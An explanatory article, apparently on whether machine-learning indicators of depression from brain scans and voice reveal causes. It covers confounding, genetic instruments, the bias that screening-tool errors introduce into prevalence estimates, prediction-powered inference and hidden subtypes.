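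The researchers also tested the brain scores in a separate group of 134 patients with major depression and 62 healthy people. A model using the scores distinguished patients from healthy people with an area under the curve of 0.802. This supports a link with depression, but it does not replicate the forecast because the patients were already ill. The scores did not differ significantly between healthy people and patients with alcohol use disorder, anorexia or bulimia. But the anorexia and bulimia groups had only 52 and 41 people, and the researchers report no direct comparison between depression and the other disorders.

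The choice of brain region also came from the IMAGEN cohort, where *Genetic risk dependent brain markers of resilience* (2025) had identified the visual network in a study of childhood trauma and emotional symptoms at age 19. A stronger replication would fix the region, scores and prediction formula in advance, then follow a new group of healthy young people.

### Which parts of the mechanism have support?

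Lu and colleagues suggest that in people at risk of depression, fixed ideas about anger overpower what the eyes see. This proposal combines several claims, and the evidence for them differs:

| Claim | Evidence | How well supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Too strong a constraint biases an artificial network towards negative emotions | The researchers changed the constraint and retrained the network five times at each setting | Well supported for this network |
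| Some participants' brains work like the overconstrained network | Their brain responses resembled its output on one measure | Suggestive |
| These participants mistake neutral faces for angry ones | They watched the faces passively, without reporting what they saw | Not tested |
| This bias contributes to depression | The brain scores came before the later symptoms and were related to genetic risk | Possible, but not tested |

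The resemblance measure is weak evidence for the second claim. It sorts the 256 numbers from the brain and the 256 from the network into 40 ranges and compares how many fall into each, so shuffling a participant's numbers would not change the score. Two systems could therefore match closely while representing faces in quite different ways.

Changing a setting in the network was a real experiment, which is an advantage over most attribution studies, but it was done on software. It shows that an excessive constraint can produce a negative bias, though other faults might produce the same bias. In people, the researchers only observed that brain scores and symptoms were correlated.

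### Three other explanations for a link

Confounding is possible because childhood abuse could change how someone responds to angry faces and separately raise their risk of depression. Lu and colleagues adjusted for family stress using 16 questions, but a short questionnaire cannot capture everything about a childhood.

The illness may have changed the indicator (**reverse causation**). This is the natural reading of most voice findings. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* concludes that its voice marker "likely reflects the consequences of depression" and presents this as an advantage. That may help with detection, but a consequence of depression cannot explain why the depression began.

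Repeated measurements help show whether an indicator changed before or after a person's symptoms did. Keck School of Medicine's *USC researchers to develop AI-powered platform to predict depression* (2026) announces a project to collect data on brain activity, sleep and smartphone use from students with depression. Such data could show whether sleep deteriorates before mood does. However, because these students are already depressed, the project is better suited to finding what worsens depression than to finding what first caused it.

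An indicator linked to depression may reflect another disorder that many of the patients also have. *Brain aging patterns among nine neurological disorders* used a model to estimate people's age from brain scans. The brains of patients with depression looked older than expected by 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.72 for patients with tobacco use disorder. The study did not account for patients who had both disorders. If 39% of the patients with depression also had tobacco use disorder, and nobody in the healthy group did, tobacco use disorder could explain the whole gap for depression (0.39 × 0.72 = 0.28).

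Di, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the associations between voice pitch and major depressive disorder*, tried to rule out such explanations. They compared Chinese women with and without recurrent depression, and excluded patients who were dependent on nicotine. To keep differences between hospitals from distorting the results, they analysed 27 hospitals separately, adjusted for background noise and accent, and pooled the results for 5,681 women. Of 30 pitch features, 20 were associated with depression. Sixteen of these associations were replicated among 1,084 other women interviewed six years later.

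Patients had longer and more upsetting interviews than the comparison group, which could also have affected their voices. Di and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers to a neutral question about body weight. Fifteen of the 16 associations had the same direction as before. This is much stronger evidence of a link than a high attribution in one dataset. But all the patients spoke in outpatient clinics, whereas some of the comparison group spoke in community health centres. Repeating the study with the same procedure would not necessarily remove any effect of the room.

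The researchers also wanted to separate the effects of current low mood from a lasting predisposition to depression. Eleven of the features were associated with current symptoms, but this analysis combined patients and healthy women, so it partly repeated the original comparison. Three features shared genetic influences with depression, perhaps because the same genes affect voice and mood separately, or because genes contribute to depression, which then changes the voice.

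### Testing a proposed cause

Replication shows that a link is not a fluke, but a confounded link can replicate perfectly. Genetic instruments can address some confounding. People inherit their genetic variants at conception, so later depression or unemployment cannot have changed them. If variants that bring puberty forward also raise the risk of depression, early puberty may be a cause. The calculation is:

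effect of puberty on depression = variant's effect on depression / variant's effect on puberty

If a genetic variant brings puberty forward by 0.1 years and raises the risk of depression by 0.2 percentage points, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points for each year of earlier puberty. This estimate is correct only if the variant affects depression solely through the timing of puberty, so researchers usually combine many variants and check whether they give similar estimates.

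*Scientists Studied DNA From 100,000 Depressed Teens* (Gray, 2026) describes a study that compared 106,684 people whose depression began in adolescence or early adulthood with 451,042 people without depression. The genetic analyses suggested that earlier puberty, especially earlier menstruation in girls, may contribute to the risk of early-onset depression.

The genetic results for the brain indicator do not provide a comparable test. Lu and colleagues started with variants already linked to depression and other disorders, and found one that was also related to the overregularized score. An instrument should instead be chosen because it affects the brain score, and then tested for an effect on depression. The published statistics also need checking, because the p-value of 0.000004 implies a confidence interval starting at about 0.016, but the published interval starts at 0.004. For pitch,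 Di and colleagues found no single variant with a clear enough effect to use as an instrument.

A trial that changes the proposed cause would be the most direct test. Researchers could randomly assign people to training that makes them better at reading ambiguous faces, or to a similar task without that benefit. They would need to show that the training changed the brain score and that fewer people in the training group later became depressed. Lu and colleagues cite a trial in which magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex relieved depression. That makes the visual cortex a reasonable target, but stimulation could have worked for reasons unrelated to the mechanism they propose.

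### Using the score as a diagnosis

The second use of indicators does not require the model to identify causes. Suppose researchers want to know whether depression is more common in smokers. They have voice recordings of a whole cohort but cannot afford to interview everyone, so they count a person as depressed if a screening tool flags them.

In this invented cohort, 10% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have depression, and the tool detects 70% of them in both groups. But smoking makes some healthy people hoarse, and the tool mistakes this for a sign of depression. Its specificity is 65% in smokers and 75% in non-smokers. For every 1,000 people in each group:

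| Group | Depressed and flagged | Not depressed but flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 70 | 315 | 385 (38.5%) |
| Non-smokers | 70 | 225 | 295 (29.5%) |

The researchers would find depression to be nine percentage points more common in smokers, although the true difference is zero. A larger cohort would make them more confident in this false result. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 5 to 13 points with 1,000 people in each group, and about 8 to 10 points with 10,000.

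Errors that are equally common in both groups distort the comparison less. If the tool had a specificity of 75% for everyone, and 20% of smokers but 10% of non-smokers had depression, it would flag 34% of smokers and 29.5% of non-smokers. The difference would shrink from 10 points to 4.5, but smokers would still have the higher rate. Unequal errors can create a difference or hide one. If the tool's specificity were about 81% for smokers but still 75% for non-smokers, it would flag 29.5% of both groups.

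Researchers who know the tool's accuracy in each group can correct the figures:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For smokers this gives (0.385 − 0.35)/0.35 = 10%, and for non-smokers (0.295 − 0.25)/0.45 = 10%. But using the average specificity of 70% for both groups would give about 21% for smokers and −1% for non-smokers. The correction would then increase the false difference from 9 points to more than 22, and the researchers could tell that something was wrong only from the impossible negative figure.

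Studies are often too small to measure accuracy in each group. *Validating the efficacy and value proposition of mental fitness vocal biomarkers* compared people with the worst and best scores from a voice tool. Men with the worst scores were 5.0 times as likely to have elevated symptoms as men with the best scores. For women, the ratio was 1.9. There were only 42 men, and the confidence interval for their ratio ran from 0.9 to 28.9, so the study could not establish whether the tool worked differently for men and women.

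Pregnancy could cause a similar problem. The voice model that Wiley and colleagues tested on pregnant women agreed better with one depression questionnaire than with another. They recommend validating a tool for a specific combination of population, speaking task and questionnaire. A researcher comparing depression in pregnant women and other women would need to validate the tool this way for both groups before using its score.

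### Correcting the estimate with interviews

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a method that does not require the tool's sensitivity and specificity in advance. Researchers run the model on the whole cohort and also interview a random subsample. The interviews show how far the predictions are wrong on average, and the researchers subtract that error:

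estimate = average prediction in the cohort − (average prediction in the subsample − share found by interview)

Suppose the model predicts that 18% of the cohort have depression. In the subsample it predicts 19%, but interviewers find depression in 13%. The model therefore overestimates by 6 points in the subsample, so the corrected estimate for the cohort is 18 − 6 = 12%. This is lower than the 13% found by interview because the subsample happened to have higher predicted risks than the rest of the cohort.

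The idea comes from survey statistics, where researchers have long used easily obtained information about everyone in a population to improve estimates from a small sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to modern prediction models and to other quantities, including the regression coefficients that cohort studies often report. The method allows for a biased and opaque model, and researchers don't need to know which features the model used.

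The confidence interval depends on how accurate the model is. For an average, its half-width is:

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the predictions / N)

Here n is the number of people interviewed and N is the number with predictions only. If the model is accurate, its errors vary little and the interval is narrower than with interviews alone, but a poor model can make it wider.

Later versions of the method multiply every prediction by a weight, λ, which *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes as a way to adapt to the quality of the model. At 0, the researchers use only the interviews, and at 1 they apply the full correction. In the example above, a weight of 0.5 gives 9 + 13 − 9.5 = 12.5%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight.

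The screening tool for non-smokers shows why this matters. Suppose researchers interview 500 non-smokers and have yes-or-no results from the tool for another 10,000:

| Method | 95% margin of error around 10% |
|---|---|
| Interviews alone | ±2.6 points |
| Full correction (weight of 1) | ±4.2 points |
| Best weight (about 0.19) | ±2.5 points |

The 10,000 voice results make the estimate less precise at full weight, and with the best weight they improve it only about as much as 45 extra interviews would. A tool with this accuracy, close to what Kintsugi published for its voice software, would therefore save a cohort study few interviews. A model that gave well-calibrated probabilities instead of yes-or-no results might do better.

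The basic version of the method also assumes that the people interviewed represent the same population as the rest, and that the researchers trained the model on other data. If depressed people are more likely to refuse an interview, the correction will be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases in which the groups differ, but researchers must know how they differ.

To compare smokers and non-smokers, researchers need to interview people in both groups and correct each group's rate separately. If half the cohort smokes, the tool flags an average of 34%, compared with 10% in interviews. Subtracting the same 24 points from both groups would leave 14.5% for smokers and 5.5% for non-smokers, preserving the false nine-point difference. Subtracting 28.5 points for smokers and 19.5 for non-smokers gives 10% for both.

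Even a perfect correction would give only the result the researchers would have obtained by interviewing everyone. It would not remove any errors in the interviews or show what causes any link between smoking and depression.

### The case for hidden subtypes

Some researchers expect indicators to do more than predict existing diagnoses. If depression is several illnesses with different causes, averaging over all patients could hide those causes. Geraci (2026) argues in *Heterogeneity in Major Depression* that a single model for everyone will fail because there are different types of depression, such as one dominated by loss of pleasure and another involving inflammation. In his analyses, genetic data helped explain some patients' responses and clinical scales helped explain others'. Geraci founded Netramark, which develops AI for clinical trials, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

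The largest example uses brain scans. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed scans of 1,590 patients and 1,308 healthy people in *Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression*. Their model was designed to separate brain activity specific to depression from variation that both groups share. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar people without labels, then divided the patients into two subtypes. Compared with healthy people, the first subtype had increased activity in visual, attention and other networks, and the second had decreased activity.

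Patients with the first subtype did better after treatment in several datasets. In three small groups that received magnetic stimulation, depression scores fell by an average of 11.0, 8.8 and 20.9 points for patients with the first subtype, compared with 6.0, 2.3 and 16.8 for those with the second. This consistency is encouraging, especially since the researchers did not retrain the model for these patients.

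Some of the drug results are weaker than they appear. In one hospital dataset, 92.0% of patients with the first subtype responded to medication, compared with 74.3% of those with the second. Zheng and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 11.48, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But only 60 patients received medication, and the percentages imply that 23 of 25 responded in the first subtype and 26 of 35 in the second. Those counts give a statistic of about 3.1 (p = 0.08). Treating the rounded percentages as counts, as if each subtype had 100 patients, gives the published value.

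The subtypes may also reflect how long people had been ill. Patients with the first subtype had been ill for less time on average, as had people who responded to treatment. Zheng and colleagues report that illness duration and medication did not affect their grouping. Still, if one subtype does better on every treatment, knowing a patient's subtype helps a doctor predict how the patient will do but not choose a treatment.

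### Clusters without separate illnesses

Critics of subtyping doubt that the clusters are separate illnesses. In *Does Biological Subtyping of Brain Structure in Schizophrenia Bring Us Personalized Psychiatry?*, Van Haren (2026) discusses a review of 18 schizophrenia studies, which usually found one group with widespread brain abnormalities, one with abnormalities in particular regions and one with few abnormalities. But the regions differed from study to study, and the groups' symptoms differed mostly in severity. Van Haren points out that clustering algorithms produce clusters even when the underlying differences are continuous.

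Such clusters can look convincing even when an illness has no separate types. If its severity follows a bell curve, an algorithm set to find two clusters will divide the patients near the average. The mean severity of the two clusters will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, a very large gap, and the same division will appear in the next large sample. Replication therefore shows that a division is stable, but not that it separates two illnesses.

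*Identifying transdiagnostic neurobiomarkers for precision major psychiatric disorders via machine learning* similarly distinguishes a reproducible result from a valid subtype. It also attributes the failure of most brain-imaging subtypes to reproduce to misuse of machine-learning methods. Zheng and colleagues' own replication is mixed. Patients with the first subtype had more activity than healthy people in the middle occipital area, part of the visual system, in the main dataset, but less in a second dataset of 1,248 patients.

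Researchers can check whether clusters are clearer than chance would produce. *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* compared its clusters with those from simulated data that had the same correlations but no groups. The real clusters were significantly clearer in both the original and replication samples, which is a good answer to the objection that the algorithm would have found such clusters in any data. However, two-cluster and three-cluster solutions both passed the test, so it did not determine how many types there are.

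Inflammation may be a more promising basis for subtypes because it suggests a treatment. *Machine learning for immune biomarkers in severe mental illness*, a systematic review, describes three studies of schizophrenia or psychosis that each placed 30–36% of patients in a high-inflammation group. In one, 20% of healthy people were also in that group. In another, the high- and low-inflammation patients did not differ significantly in symptom severity, cognitive performance or length of illness.

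To test whether inflammation causes some patients' symptoms, researchers could measure it, then randomly assign patients in both the high- and low-inflammation groups to an anti-inflammatory drug or a placebo. If the drug reduced inflammation and helped only the high-inflammation group, doctors would have a reason to treat that group differently. If it helped both groups equally, the grouping would do little to help doctors choose who should receive the drug, even if the two groups were clearly separated in the original data.
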